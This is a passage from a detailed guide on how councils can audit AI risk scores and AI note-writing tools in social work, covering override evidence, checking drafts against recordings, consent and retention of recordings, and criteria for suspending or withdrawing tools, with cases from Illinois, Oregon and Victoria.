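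It is much less clear whether staff made decisions more accurate. In their first analysis, Stapleton and colleagues found the tool alone 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff using it. When they used the data and preparation method the county later recommended, the tool alone was 2 points less accurate than staff using it. The researchers no longer think their data can settle the question. A council with a smaller dataset and no outside researchers should be cautious about announcing that staff using the tool are more accurate than the tool alone, or less accurate.

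Allegheny County still describes the tool as part of its call screening, but the tool has changed since these studies. The first version predicted both new reports and removals from home, while later versions predict only removals. By April 2024, screeners saw a "high-risk protocol" label instead of a number on the reports with the strongest recommendation to investigate. The research from 2016 to 2018 therefore can't show how today's screeners treat the current version.

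### The case for deferring

All of these tests assume that independent judgement is worth keeping. But if staff usually make matters worse when they depart from a tool's advice, a service that encourages them to do so harms the people it is meant to help.

The bail study is the best evidence for this view. Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. For each judge, the researchers estimated what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, so that a strict judge would not look skilled just for releasing fewer people. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

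Those mistakes harm people. A judge may detain a defendant needlessly or release one who goes on to commit a crime against someone else. Child protection has similar failures. Before Allegheny County had its tool, call screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and screened out one in four of the highest-risk ones, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The county measured risk with the tool itself, so these figures can't prove that staff were wrong. Still, someone who favors deferring to the tool could fairly ask why families should accept such inconsistency to preserve professionals' discretion.

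The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They were similar to their colleagues in age, politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to factors such as mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. This suggests that some people can learn to override well, but that is little help to a service that cannot identify them.

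### Outcomes that nobody sees

To find out whether overrides help, a service needs to know what would have happened without them, which is often impossible. If a judge detains a man, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem because outcomes, or labels, exist only for the people a decision-maker selected, in this case those the judge released.

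Suppose a tool recommends 100 investigations, and social workers carry out 80 of them. The council learns what they found in those 80 families, but nothing about the other 20 unless another report comes in. If the council uses only the 80 to calculate how often the tool was right, it leaves out every case in which staff thought the tool was wrong.

Assumptions about how detained defendants would have behaved if released can reverse a study's conclusion. Angelova and colleagues calculated their result assuming that all of them would have behaved well, and then assuming that all would have behaved badly. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption.

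The researchers narrowed this range by using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random. Judges therefore saw similar defendants, but they released different shares of them. In an invented example, judges who release 80% of defendants below a certain risk score see 12% of those released miss court or face a new arrest, and judges who release 90% see 14%. If the trend continues, the figure would be 16% if judges released everyone in the group, as an algorithm with that score as its cut-off would. Repeating this at many cut-offs gives an estimate for the algorithm that the researchers can compare with each judge.

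A council that assigns reports by rota could try the same method. But at 200 reports a month, it would take nearly 16 years to match the number of cases in the bail study, and even that study could not reliably rank individual judges.

Another approach is to use an outcome that is recorded whether or not staff intervene. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) used hospital records in a randomised trial of a child protection score in Colorado, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers could see the score for some families but not for others. When they could see it, hospital admissions for child injuries were 21% lower, although the teams did not carry out more investigations, either overall or of children with high scores.

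The trial also provides the best evidence to set against the bail study. Grimon and Mills estimate that social workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone. It was legally and practically impossible to let the algorithm decide cases, so the trial had no group for that comparison, and the estimate depends on modelling rather than on the experiment. There is stronger evidence for the effect of having access to the score.

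The two settings differ in ways that probably matter. The judges generally made up their minds from a short report before they had spoken to the defendant, and the hearing usually lasted less than five minutes. Their only legal aim was to prevent missed court dates and new arrests, the same outcomes the algorithm predicted. The social workers discussed each family together and had details of the new allegation that the score left out. Their aim was also wider than what the score predicted, since a child at moderate risk of entering care may gain much more from another visit than a child at high risk. Overrides are likely to help most when a council's staff have relevant information that the tool lacks, and when the tool predicts only part of what the council cares about.

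### Fairness, circumstances and contest

Even a tool that makes fewer mistakes than staff may spread them unfairly across groups. In Allegheny County, staff reduced the racial gap that the tool alone would have produced. But people are not reliably fairer than software. The bail results were similar for defendants of different races, and the judges who overrode the tool badly were the ones who cared more about race. Fairness is therefore a reason to measure both staff and tool errors for each group, and it supports human judgement only where staff do better.

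A second objection to deference is that staff must decide about one family using a score that describes people with similar records. The teacher who rang about a seven-year-old's bruise may know that his violent stepfather moved out last week, or moved back in. A worker who ignored such a fact because most overrides are mistaken would be applying an average to a case she has good reason to think is unusual. But most judges in the bail study also had information that the algorithm lacked, and it made their decisions worse. A service could ask staff to name the specific fact that justifies an override, then check over time which kinds of fact turn out to matter.

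People also need to be able to contest a decision. According to the MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group found that the Allegheny tool had no mechanism for amending past data. A mother whose file contains a false allegation from years ago can explain this to a social worker. But if the worker is following a score still based partly on that allegation, her explanation won't affect the decision, and neither of them may realise why. Even if the tool is accurate on average, that doesn't address her objection, because she is disputing a fact about her own family.

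None of these replies shows that staff should always have the last word. A council might run planted cases, follow up outcomes as well as it can, and find that its screeners do more harm than good when they override one kind of recommendation. It would then have a good argument for making the tool's answer the default in those cases. To do that openly, it would have to approve a new role statement, establish that the law allows it, give families a way to correct their data, and tell them how it reached the decision. If staff drift into following the tool, decisions may be just as automatic, but nobody will have tested whether the tool's answer should be the default, and the council's letter will still tell the family that a social worker decided.

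## Auditing tools that write notes and assessments

A tool that drafts notes may give staff no recommendation to override, so an auditor needs another way to check how they use it. The draft can still affect decisions, because it shapes which parts of a conversation enter the record and how they are worded. Joung, Nam and colleagues point out in *Making Visible, Making Invisible* that social work records help determine who is eligible for a service and whose needs it recognises. A manager approving a care package, a new social worker or a judge may read the record without having heard the conversation. Hilborne (2026) reports a warning in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* that social workers' use of these tools is already affecting the integrity of written documents.

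### Transcript, summary and analysis

One product can do several jobs. According to Iriss, a Scottish organisation that supports social services, Magic Notes records and transcribes a conversation, then produces a summary with action points that staff can copy into the case system. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* explains that some tools also produce documents formatted for public bodies' systems. An auditor needs to separate these parts, even though a busy worker may think of them all as "the note".

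Suppose a social worker asks an 81-year-old man how he gets upstairs.

| Layer | Text the tool produces | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | "I manage the stairs if my daughter's here. She comes when she can." | Whether these are the right words from the right speaker |
| Summary | Manages stairs with support from daughter. | Whether it matters that she isn't always there |
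| Analysis or proposed action | Mobility needs met by family. No equipment required. | Whether he is safe, and what the council should do |

Nothing in the summary is false, but the man may be climbing the stairs alone on most days, and a manager who reads only the summary wouldn't know to ask about it. By the third row, the software has produced an answer to the question the social worker visited to assess.

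*Ambient scribes as narrative technologies*, a Durham University paper on medicine, compares note-writing software to another clinician in the room, who selects what to include and brings in assumptions, rather than to a stenographer. The comparison fits summaries and analysis better than plain transcripts, although a transcript that attributes a daughter's words to her father could also mislead.

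A role statement should therefore approve each layer separately. For example, a council might allow transcripts and summaries for all visits but keep proposed actions switched off in child protection.

### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

The fullest UK evidence on how staff use these tools comes from *Scribe and Prejudice*, a study that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, published in February 2026. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care. (Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026) counts the senior staff separately from the 39.)

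Many social workers welcomed the time they saved. But BASW's *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that one worker, when checking a draft, found that a tool had indicated suicidal ideation although the client had never mentioned thoughts of suicide. Others complained of "gibberish" or found the output "not as person-centred". Gibberish is probably the least dangerous of these faults, since anyone who reads the note will see it. A false statement about suicide is harder to spot and could stay in the person's records for years.

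Social workers had to sign off what the tool produced, but they did very different amounts of checking first. According to CASCAIDr, some spent an hour on it, while others skimmed the draft and pasted it into the record. *Scribe and Prejudice* (Parker, 2026), written for the Probation Institute, also describes a range from minutes to hours. It reports the study's conclusion that social workers take full responsibility for the tools but have very different ideas of what being the "human in the loop" involves.

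Some of that variation may be sensible, because an assessment for court deserves more checking than a note of a routine phone call. An auditor should therefore compare checking times within one type of document. The interviews also can't establish how often tools make errors or how many errors staff miss. A worker who skims drafts might never learn what she missed, and one who knows she ought to check may exaggerate how long she spends on it. Somebody has to check the documents against the recordings to measure either kind of error.

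### Comparing the recording, the draft and the signed record

For each note, the auditor needs the recording, the tool's first draft, and the record the worker signed. The auditor then compares them in four steps.

1. Choose 50 notes at random, covering different workers and types of visit.
2. Divide each first draft into checkable statements. "He fell twice in March and now sleeps downstairs" contains two.
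3. Listen to the recording and mark each statement as supported or unsupported. A statement is unsupported if nobody said it, if the draft gives it to the wrong person, or if the draft turns a possibility into a fact.
4. Look for each unsupported statement in the signed record.

The person doing the third step should not see the signed record, because knowing that a colleague left a sentence in might make it seem more plausible. A second person can repeat the step for ten of the notes to check that both apply the same standard.

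In this invented example, the 50 drafts hold 1,000 checkable statements.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Statements in the first drafts | 1,000 |
| Unsupported statements in the first drafts | 12 |
| Unsupported statements that workers corrected or removed | 3 |
| Unsupported statements left after sign-off | 9 |

The catch rate is 3 out of 12, or 25%. If the nine remaining errors are in nine different notes, 18% of the signed notes contain something that the recording doesn't support. The supplier could still truthfully advertise that 98.8% of the tool's statements are supported, and the council could add that its staff review every draft.

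Twelve errors are too few to estimate a catch rate precisely. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 9% to 53%, so the council can reject the claim that its staff catch nearly everything, but it couldn't tell whether a result of 40% next year was a real improvement. It could get a tighter estimate by planting errors in drafts the tool writes from acted conversations.

The auditor should also rate how serious each error is before finding out whether the worker caught it. If two of the 12 errors could have changed a decision and workers caught both, the team may be focusing on important errors and leaving minor ones, such as a wrong bus number, alone. If the three errors they caught were all misspelt names, the 25% catch rate makes their checking look better than it is.

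At an hour a note, the comparison takes more than a working week, so most services could do it only once or twice a year. Between audits, they can run quicker checks using data from the case system. A person who reads 240 words a minute needs five minutes for a 1,200-word draft, so a worker who signs one after 40 seconds can't have read it all. The amount of editing is less informative, because a worker may rewrite half a draft to suit her own style and miss a false statement, or make only one edit but delete a sentence that would have sent a crisis team to someone's home.

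None of these checks can cover notes that staff write with an unapproved assistant, because the service has no first draft to examine.

### Finding what the draft leaves out

The summary about the stairs would pass the four-step comparison, because the daughter does help. To find omissions, the auditor has to start from the recording. An experienced social worker who hasn't seen the draft listens and lists the points that a later reader would need. Suppose she lists 250 points across the 50 recordings, the first drafts lack 40 of them, and workers restore eight before signing. The workers have then repaired 20% of the omissions, and 32 points are still missing. Two listeners won't agree on every point, so the auditor could count only those that both chose.

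Social workers also leave things out when they write notes themselves. In a two-week trial of an AI scribe by Joung and colleagues, four South Korean social workers who support older people at home reported that the tool brought up information they had missed during interviews. The trial was tiny, and the researchers had designed the tool, but it is a good reason not to assume that notes written without one are complete. The auditor can repeat the exercise on some recorded visits where the worker wrote the note without the tool.

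Some details missing from a note are also missing from the recording. Katri Ylönen, who teaches social care in Finland, argues that the software picks up what people say but not signs such as visible distress or poor health. According to Verkkouutiset's *Asiantuntija tekoälystä sosiaalialalla*, she thinks a later worker may then struggle to see how serious the situation is. Workers could describe what they see aloud during the visit, but they often make sense of it only afterwards, and it would be strange to do in front of a frightened parent. A simpler remedy is for the worker, before opening the draft, to write two lines about what she saw. The auditor can then check whether those observations reached the signed record.

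A service might want to use a language model to look for omissions, since it could read every note. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tested something similar at a large Canadian child welfare agency. The agency was worried that it stayed involved with some families for too long. When the agency starts working with a family, a caseworker agrees a service plan that sets goals, such as a father learning to control his anger. The researchers used a language model to find case notes with information relevant to these goals, and compared its answers with their own labels.

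They concluded that such tools could signal progress on a case or departures from the plan, but failed to detect developments that take social work training to recognise, which were where practitioners would have wanted help. A model might therefore do the clerical part of an audit, such as matching statements in a draft to passages in a transcript, with a person checking a sample, but it is a poor choice for deciding what a note should have contained. If a service also uses a model to track cases, that model will be working from notes that another model may have drafted, and its results will omit anything the notes left out.

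### Tracing who wrote the analysis

"Mobility needs met by family" is a conclusion, so comparing it with the recording can't show whether it is right. But if the system keeps every version, the auditor can check whether the worker or the tool wrote it. Suppose the 50 signed records contain 120 analytical sentences. The worker wrote 30 of them, edited 24 from the draft, and left 66, or 55%, exactly as the tool wrote them. If the unedited share was 30% a year earlier for similar visits, staff are leaving more of the analysis to the software.

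A worker may have left a sentence in the tool's draft unchanged because she had reached the same conclusion, or even said it aloud during the visit, so an unchanged sentence isn't necessarily a fault. The auditor can choose a few of these sentences and ask her what led to them. If she judged the matter herself, she can probably name the facts that persuaded her, including some that aren't in the draft. It helps if she saved a short conclusion of her own before reading the tool's.

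AI can also improve a worker's analysis. Iriss describes three workshops in which 16 Scottish justice social workers assessed fictional cases and then experimented with ChatGPT. They valued it as a "critical friend" that questioned their assumptions, and one said that knowing a case too well can narrow a worker's view. They also liked that it could turn bullet points into a cohesive narrative. This saves a lot of typing, but the analysis often lies in the links between the points. For example, combining "mother missed two appointments" and "mother started a new job" into a narrative requires deciding whether one explains the other.

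#### Cornwall Council v M and F

The independent social worker in the Cornwall case used AI in much this way, having Copilot turn her notes into a report. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judgment appears to be the first in England to consider an expert witness's use of AI in detail.

The judge accepted the use of AI to improve a report's language and presentation. But Copilot had also produced the analysis, the subheadings, the layout and the way the argument developed. After hearing the expert give evidence, the judge found that the report's tone and language differed markedly from the expert's own.

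On the court's sliding scale, the line therefore fell somewhere between using AI to improve how an expert expresses her analysis and using it to construct the analysis for her. Crossing that line reduced the report's weight but did not exclude it. The reasoning was partly about accountability. Experts in family cases must identify anyone who carried out a test, examination or interview for their report, and the judge thought that using AI could resemble involving a third party, depending on how it was used.

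The court criticised the expert's use of AI and the lack of rigour and clarity of thought in her written and oral evidence. It took the Copilot remarks left in two reports as a sign that she had not checked the reports adequately. The reports had other problems, but it was unclear whether these came from the AI or from her notes. A three-way comparison, with the notes in place of the recording, could help to show whether a mistake was already in her notes or first appeared in the draft, in which case the software introduced it and she failed to catch it.

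The judge also referred to guidance from the Academy of Experts, which classes summarising information as low-risk. That may suit an expert summarising papers that everyone in court can read, but in a social work record, the summary may be all that later readers see. A council should therefore consider the man on the stairs before adopting the same classification.

The Civil Justice Council has since distinguished more finely between AI that generates the substance of a document and AI that influences it. AI can influence a document by affecting which facts a person selects or how she evaluates them, even if she writes every word, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents*. The Council recommends that witnesses of fact declare that AI did neither. In the Society's example, an employee uses AI to turn notes on a failed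 software project into a polished account. The AI might strengthen a causal link or choose which events to emphasise, and checking the account for obvious errors wouldn't show whether the AI had influenced its substance. The recommendations are for civil courts, not social work records, but an auditor can also ask whether AI generated a record's substance and whether it influenced it.

### Asking the person described

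The person described in a record can notice things that an auditor can't. Social Work England reports that some social workers and employers in England worry that AI alters people's voices in case records. A woman who said "he frightens me when he's had a drink" may not recognise herself in "client reports concerns regarding partner's alcohol use", even though an auditor would mark the statement as supported.

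Somebody other than the worker can read a sample of notes back to the people they describe and ask what is wrong, what is missing, and whether each note sounds like what the person meant. The auditor should record the answers separately from the errors found using the recordings. A parent may dispute an accurate note because she disagrees with the social worker, and someone who needs the service may politely accept a poor one. Some people will need an advocate or interpreter. The service should never post a record to a home where a violent partner might open it.

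These conversations take time, but they may prevent harm that an internal audit would find too late. BASW quotes the Ada Lovelace study's point that records can help people understand significant events in their lives and seek redress when things go wrong, but an adult who asks for her childhood file decades later will have no recording to check it against.

### Consent and keeping recordings

Iriss advises telling clients when an approved AI tool is being used in their case, letting them opt out where appropriate, and disclosing when AI helped to produce a document. Clients who agree to a recording so that the social worker can write notes may not expect an auditor they don't know to listen to it weeks later. The worker should explain this at the start and let them refuse the audit without refusing the note-taking tool.

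A parent under investigation may not feel free to refuse anything, so her agreement is weak protection. The council needs legal advice on whether it can rely on consent. The recording may also capture other people, such as a child who walks in. Whatever the legal basis, the worker needs to be able to stop the recording and write the note by hand without being penalised for taking longer.

The audit also conflicts with a good privacy practice, which is to delete recordings quickly. If the supplier deletes the audio as soon as the draft is ready, the worker can't replay an uncertain passage and the auditor can't check anything. Keeping every recording for years would create an archive of people's most private conversations. A council could choose a middle course:

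- Keep each recording until the worker has signed the record, with a limit of, say, 14 days.
- Have the system select a small random sample for audit, and tell workers which notes it chose only after they sign.
- Delete the sampled recordings after 30 days, keeping the auditor's results and the first drafts for longer.
- Pause deletion if there is a complaint, a court case or a serious incident.

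The limits are examples, and the council should set its own with its data protection officer. People who refuse recording will be missing from the sample, and they may be the ones who trust the council least. The auditor should report how many refused and include some of their handwritten notes when talking with people about their records.

### Time saved in Swindon

Services usually judge these tools by how much time they save. In the Swindon pilot, which the government cited when it announced its national guidance, administrative time fell by 63%. This may be the same result as the fall in write-up time from 4 hours to 1.5, or 62.5%. The Department of Health and Social Care also says the tool particularly helped staff with visual impairments and those whose first language isn't English. Its announcement omits the number of workers and assessments, how the time was measured, and the quality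 of the records.

Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025) cites a survey of 350 social workers who worked an average of 45 hours a week, including 29 hours on a computer or paperwork and 11 face to face with children and families. Almost a third spent no time on reflective practice. A tool that saved them even five hours a week could improve their judgement, if they used the time to think about their cases.

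Time saved can't show whether a worker used her own judgement, because not using it also saves time. Suppose two workers receive the same draft. One replays the unclear parts of the recording, restores a detail the draft left out and rewrites the conclusion, which takes her 90 minutes. The other pastes the draft in after ten minutes. If a pilot measures only time, the second worker will look like the greater success.

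People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. Iriss cites research in which AI did not speed up police officers' report writing, although other research found that officers believed it did.

The shorter conversations in Swindon need a separate check. Of the 3.5 hours saved on each assessment, one hour came from cutting the conversation from 90 minutes to 30. If the council had obtained permission to record some conversations before the tool arrived, an auditor could compare them with later ones, counting the subjects covered, the follow-up questions asked and the share of time the person spent talking. Little is lost if the missing hour was mostly silence while the worker typed. But if people usually used that time to mention things like a fall they hadn't told their daughter about, the new records will lack that information, and checking them against the new recordings won't reveal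 the gap because the person never got to say it.

Careful checking looks feasible on Swindon's figures, because replaying a whole 30-minute conversation would use up one-seventh of the time saved. Parker argues that workers need some of the saved time to review what the tool produced. A council can provide it by counting the half hour of replaying as part of the assessment when it sets caseloads.

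## When to restrict, suspend or withdraw a tool

When an audit finds that staff miss most of a tool's errors, or that a team is closing cases according to its score, someone has to decide quickly whether staff should keep using the tool. The decision is easier if the service has already set *withdrawal criteria*, the conditions under which it will restrict, suspend or end a tool's use.

### Setting the criteria before launch

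Before launch, nobody has much to lose from a strict rule about when to restrict, suspend or withdraw a tool. Two years later, the council has paid for the software and managers have praised it in public. Withdrawing the tool won't recover the money, so the spending shouldn't affect the decision, but the people responsible for it will probably help decide.

Reduced staffing is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a team screens 40 reports a day, and each takes an hour without the tool and 45 minutes with it. The tool cuts the work from 40 hours a day to 30, and the council removes the posts that supplied the other ten hours. If it later switches the tool off, the team can screen only 30 reports a day, and after five working days 50 families are waiting. The backlog will be worse if staff are out of practice or joined after the tool arrived. Keeping a poor tool may then be safer than removing it, at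 least for a few months.

Dedyaev explains such situations with the theory of path dependence, in which staying with a system gets easier each year and leaving it gets harder. He argues that moving a system back from control towards support takes a court, a legislature or a scandal, and points to the cost of reversing MiDAS. But child welfare agencies in Illinois and Oregon chose to stop using their risk scores, although both were under press scrutiny at the time.

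A usable criterion specifies a measure, a threshold, a response and the person who must act. "We will review the tool if concerns arise" leaves people to argue over all four later. If a threshold proves badly chosen, the council can change it, but the change should apply only to the next test. The council should keep the staff posts until the team has shown that it can work without the tool.

### Four responses

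These are examples for a child protection score.

| Response | Example trigger | Evidence required | Who may order it | Work the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer watching | The override rate leaves its expected range. | One signal, once the auditor has ruled out a recording error | The internal auditor | Staff use the tool as usual while the auditor reads 40 recent cases. |
| Restriction | Staff miss most planted errors about babies but catch the others. | A planted-case test and a reading of the misses | The tool's owner | The system shows no score for children under two, and staff judge those reports unaided. |
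| Suspension | Staff have used the score to close cases, or a child has come to serious harm after a low score. | One reliable document or report | The owner, or the duty manager out of hours | The team returns to its pre-launch procedure with borrowed staff, taking urgent reports first. |
| Withdrawal | The catch rate stays below the minimum after retraining, or nobody can fix the fault. | A full audit, including what the service would lose without the tool | The committee that approved the tool, on the independent auditor's advice | The team starts a permanent replacement, and the council exports the records before the contract ends. |

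If the team has stopped questioning low scores, one possible restriction is to hide every score for one type of case. Hiding only the low scores won't help, because workers would know that a blank space meant a low score.

The owner may have chosen the tool and be reluctant to stop it. The independent auditor could therefore have the power to suspend it for up to ten working days, and only the director could lift the suspension sooner. A worker shouldn't need anyone's permission to set aside a score in a case she is handling.

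Somebody also has to know how to switch the tool off, which may be difficult if the supplier has built the tool's score into the main case screen. A council can test this by working without the tool for one day a year, which also shows how many extra staff a longer suspension would need.

If the problem is that staff defer to the tool, it can keep scoring during the suspension with its results hidden, which also gives the council a fresh baseline. The scoring has to stop as well if the problem is unlawful use of people's data.

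### Breaches and trends

One document can establish a breach. If a closure note gives the score as the reason for closing a case, the tool's owner should act that day, because waiting for a second note could leave another family without a social worker. If she can be sure the misuse was limited to the team that closed the case, she may need only to cut off that team's access. Otherwise she should suspend the whole tool until she knows how far the misuse went.

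An agency can suspend a tool after a child is seriously harmed without concluding that the tool caused the harm. It urgently needs to know whether the same thing could be happening to other children, for example because a failed data feed has lowered hundreds of scores. If the logs show that the worker never opened the score, the agency can soon bring the tool back. The law may also require a suspension, as the EU AI Act will for some high-risk systems.

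Trends need confirmation because control charts give some false alarms. If every signal led to a suspension, the council would regularly remove sound tools. A different kind of evidence usually confirms a trend better than another month of the same chart. If the override rate fell because the cases became easier, it will probably still be low next month, whereas a planted-case test can show whether staff still notice errors. The rule should set a deadline for confirmation, perhaps six weeks, because the wait could otherwise last for years.

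### Who has to prove what

Suppose the council requires staff to catch 80% of the tool's errors, and they catch 21 of 30 in a planted-case test. The 95% confidence interval is 52% to 83%, so staff may or may not meet the minimum. The council must therefore assign the *burden of proof* in its rule, by specifying whether the tool stays in use without restriction when the evidence is inconclusive.

| Errors caught, out of 30 | What the 95% interval shows | If critics must prove that staff fall short | If the council must prove that staff meet the minimum |
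|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 19 | Below 80% | The tool stops | The tool stops |
| 20 to 28 | Inconclusive | The tool stays | The tool stops |
| 29 or 30 | Above 80% | The tool stays | The tool stays |

With only 30 planted errors, both rules often lead to the wrong decision. If the council must prove its case, a team that really catches 90% of errors would pass only 18% of the time. If the critics must prove theirs, a team that really catches 70% would keep its tool 73% of the time. With 120 planted errors, the team that catches 90% would pass under the first rule more than 80% of the time.

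A council can reasonably keep a chatbot that explains opening hours unless somebody shows a problem. With a child protection score, the council should have to show that the tool keeps to its intended role, because families can't run the test themselves. But it doesn't have to remove the tool after one inconclusive result. The rule could let the council keep using it for eight weeks if every worker records a provisional decision before seeing the score and the auditor plants another 60 errors.

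Suppose staff catch 41 of the 60. Together with the first test, that makes 62 of 90, and the interval is now 59% to 78%, entirely below the minimum. A second test gives a good team another chance to fail through bad luck, so the council should fix the number of tests in advance. If the combined result is still inconclusive, the tool stops because of the burden of proof.

### False alarms and delay

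Whether the tool should stay on while a suspected problem is investigated depends on the harm each mistake would do. Suppose the tool adds eight wrong decisions a week if staff have stopped checking its output, and prevents two a week if they are still checking. If the investigation takes six weeks, keeping the tool on would lead to 48 extra wrong decisions if staff have stopped checking, and suspending it would lead to 12 if they haven't.

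If the auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that the problem is real, waiting leads to an average of 0.3 × 48, or about 14 wrong decisions, and suspending leads to 0.7 × 12, or about 8, so the tool should be suspended. At a 10% chance, waiting leads to about 5 and suspending to about 11, so the tool should stay on. With these numbers, suspending leads to fewer wrong decisions whenever the chance is above 20%, which is well before anyone could be confident that something is wrong.

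A real council would be guessing at most of these figures, and some wrong decisions do more harm than others. But even a rough calculation makes people consider the harm a suspension could do, which is easy to forget after a scandal. If a false alarm led a council to suspend a tool like the Colorado score, which appeared to reduce child injuries, some children might be hurt, and probably nobody would trace their injuries to the suspension. The calculation should also include the backlog. When the evidence is mixed, a restriction is often the best choice because it limits the damage from wrongly suspending a good tool or leaving a faulty one in use.

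### Illinois: Rapid Safety Feedback

The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services ended its use of Rapid Safety Feedback in December 2017. The $366,000 program gave children who were the subject of an abuse allegation a score from 1 to 100. *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says* (Jackson and Marx, 2017) reported that, according to the department's public statements, the score rated a child's risk of being killed or severely injured in the next two years. The program was central to the reforms of George Sheldon, who became director in 2015 after a series of child deaths. His successor, Beverly Walker, ended it because it "didn't seem to be predicting much". She may have found it easier to end than Sheldon would have, since the reforms weren't hers.

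According to Gizmodo's *Illinois Scraps Child Abuse Prediction Software*, the Chicago Tribune found that the software had given 4,100 children a 90% probability of death or serious injury and 369 children a 100% probability. But it had not flagged two children under two who died after several allegations of abuse. Eckerd Connects, the nonprofit that created the program, objected in *Response Chicago Tribune Story* that 4,100 was less than 3% of the more than 150,000 cases it had analysed over two years.

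Two missed deaths are weak evidence against a tool. A tool that gave high scores to half of the children who later died would still miss both deaths in a sample of two about a quarter of the time. Walker said the tool wasn't predicting "any of the bad cases", so she may have known of others. The high scores are harder to defend, because if 90% had been a true probability, about 3,700 of the 4,100 children would have been killed or severely injured within two years, which is hard to believe.

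According to WCBU's *DCFS Ends Predictive Program* (2017), the supplier, Eckerd Connects, later regretted language suggesting that it could predict the probability of harm, and described the score as a measure of how closely a child matched a pattern. The department's public statements had given a different account of what a score of 90 meant. A clause in a role statement could have settled the score's meaning before launch.

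It could also have led to a fair test. If the program flagged 3% of cases at random, the flagged cases would include about 3% of the children who later died or were severely injured. The department could have agreed in advance to keep the program only if the flagged cases included, say, 30% of those children. Walker may well have been right to end the program, but that's difficult to check without such a criterion.

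The reports mention no replacement score. Associated Press (2017) reported that the department planned to change how it indexed and linked investigations, and was considering seeking a law that would let it keep records of unproven allegations. That might help staff notice a pattern, but it would also keep false allegations against families on file for longer. The same report describes the agency as both ending the program and "suspending" it. A service should say which it means, because people may assume that a suspended tool can return without a new approval.

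### Oregon: the Safety at Screening Tool

Oregon introduced its Safety at Screening Tool gradually, with only 11 screeners having it between December 2018 and mid-February, according to Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Research Brief*. The tool estimated how likely a child was to enter foster care or be investigated in future, and hotline workers could use their own discretion. Its developers took the idea from Allegheny County, but used only the state's child welfare records and added a "fairness correction" for racial bias.

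On 19 May 2022, the deputy director of Oregon's Department of Human Services emailed staff to say that hotline workers would stop using the tool at the end of June. Reducing disparities in investigations was one reason given in the email, according to *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022). Weeks earlier, the Associated Press had reported on racial disparities in the Allegheny tool.

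The department's spokesman gave a different explanation in Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use of Child Abuse* (2022). He said the decision had nothing to do with the press coverage or with biased results. He said the department had chosen in 2021 to replace its screening process, and that the new one, Structured Decision Making, used information about the particular family and could not include a score based on aggregate data. He would not elaborate to Ho and Burke on any disparities that had influenced the change.

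Both explanations could be true, since the department said it wanted the new process to be fairer and more accurate. But neither the public nor another agency considering something similar can tell whether the tool failed. If the department had published criteria and the tool's results against them, people would not have had to guess.

The handover looks sensible. Staff had about six weeks' notice, and the new process, Structured Decision Making, was due to begin on 30 June, as the old tool went out of use. The new process is less automated, but an auditor should still check whether hotline workers start following its result without thinking.

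Oregon had also paused a pilot of a second tool, for deciding when foster children could return to their families, because of inadequate data. The spokesman said there was "no expectation that it will be unpaused soon". Such a pause can last indefinitely without anybody deciding to end the project. A suspension should therefore have an end date, after which the tool is withdrawn unless the service has approved its return.

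### Victoria: ChatGPT in a court report

Around September 2023, a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court about a young child. The parents had been charged with sexual offences, but not against the child. The report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but elsewhere it listed the doll among "age-appropriate toys" that showed good parenting. The worker's manager approved the report, and a department lawyer noticed the odd language about a week later, on the day of another hearing. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the state's privacy regulator, found that the errors had downplayed the risk to the child but had not changed what the department or the court decided.

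OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) concerns unapproved use rather than role drift, but the regulator's response is still useful. OVIC found that the department had failed to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and secure. The worker denied entering personal information, but OVIC concluded on the balance of probabilities that the worker had entered it, including names.

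The department had issued guidance on generative AI in October 2023. OVIC thought the risks in child protection were "too great to be managed by policy and guidance alone", partly because the department could see who had visited the ChatGPT website but not what they had typed. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had visited it between July and December 2023, and ten of them replied when the department asked how they used such tools.

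On 3 September 2024, the deputy commissioner, Rachel Dixon, issued a compliance notice. The department had to forbid child protection staff from using such tools at work, block 15 named products, search regularly for similar ones to block, and prevent the use of Microsoft 365 Copilot. It also had to report four times on how well these measures were working. Disobeying such a notice is a criminal offence. No other tool replaced ChatGPT under the notice, so the work returned to the staff responsible for it.

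The department had until 5 November 2024 to put the blocks in place, about 14 months after the worker wrote the report. It could already block websites, but OVIC found no evidence that it had blocked any generative AI tool. A manager with the power to order a suspension could have acted within a day. The blocks have limits, since the notice did not cover AI features in ordinary search engines, and blocks on the department's systems can't stop workers from using their own phones.

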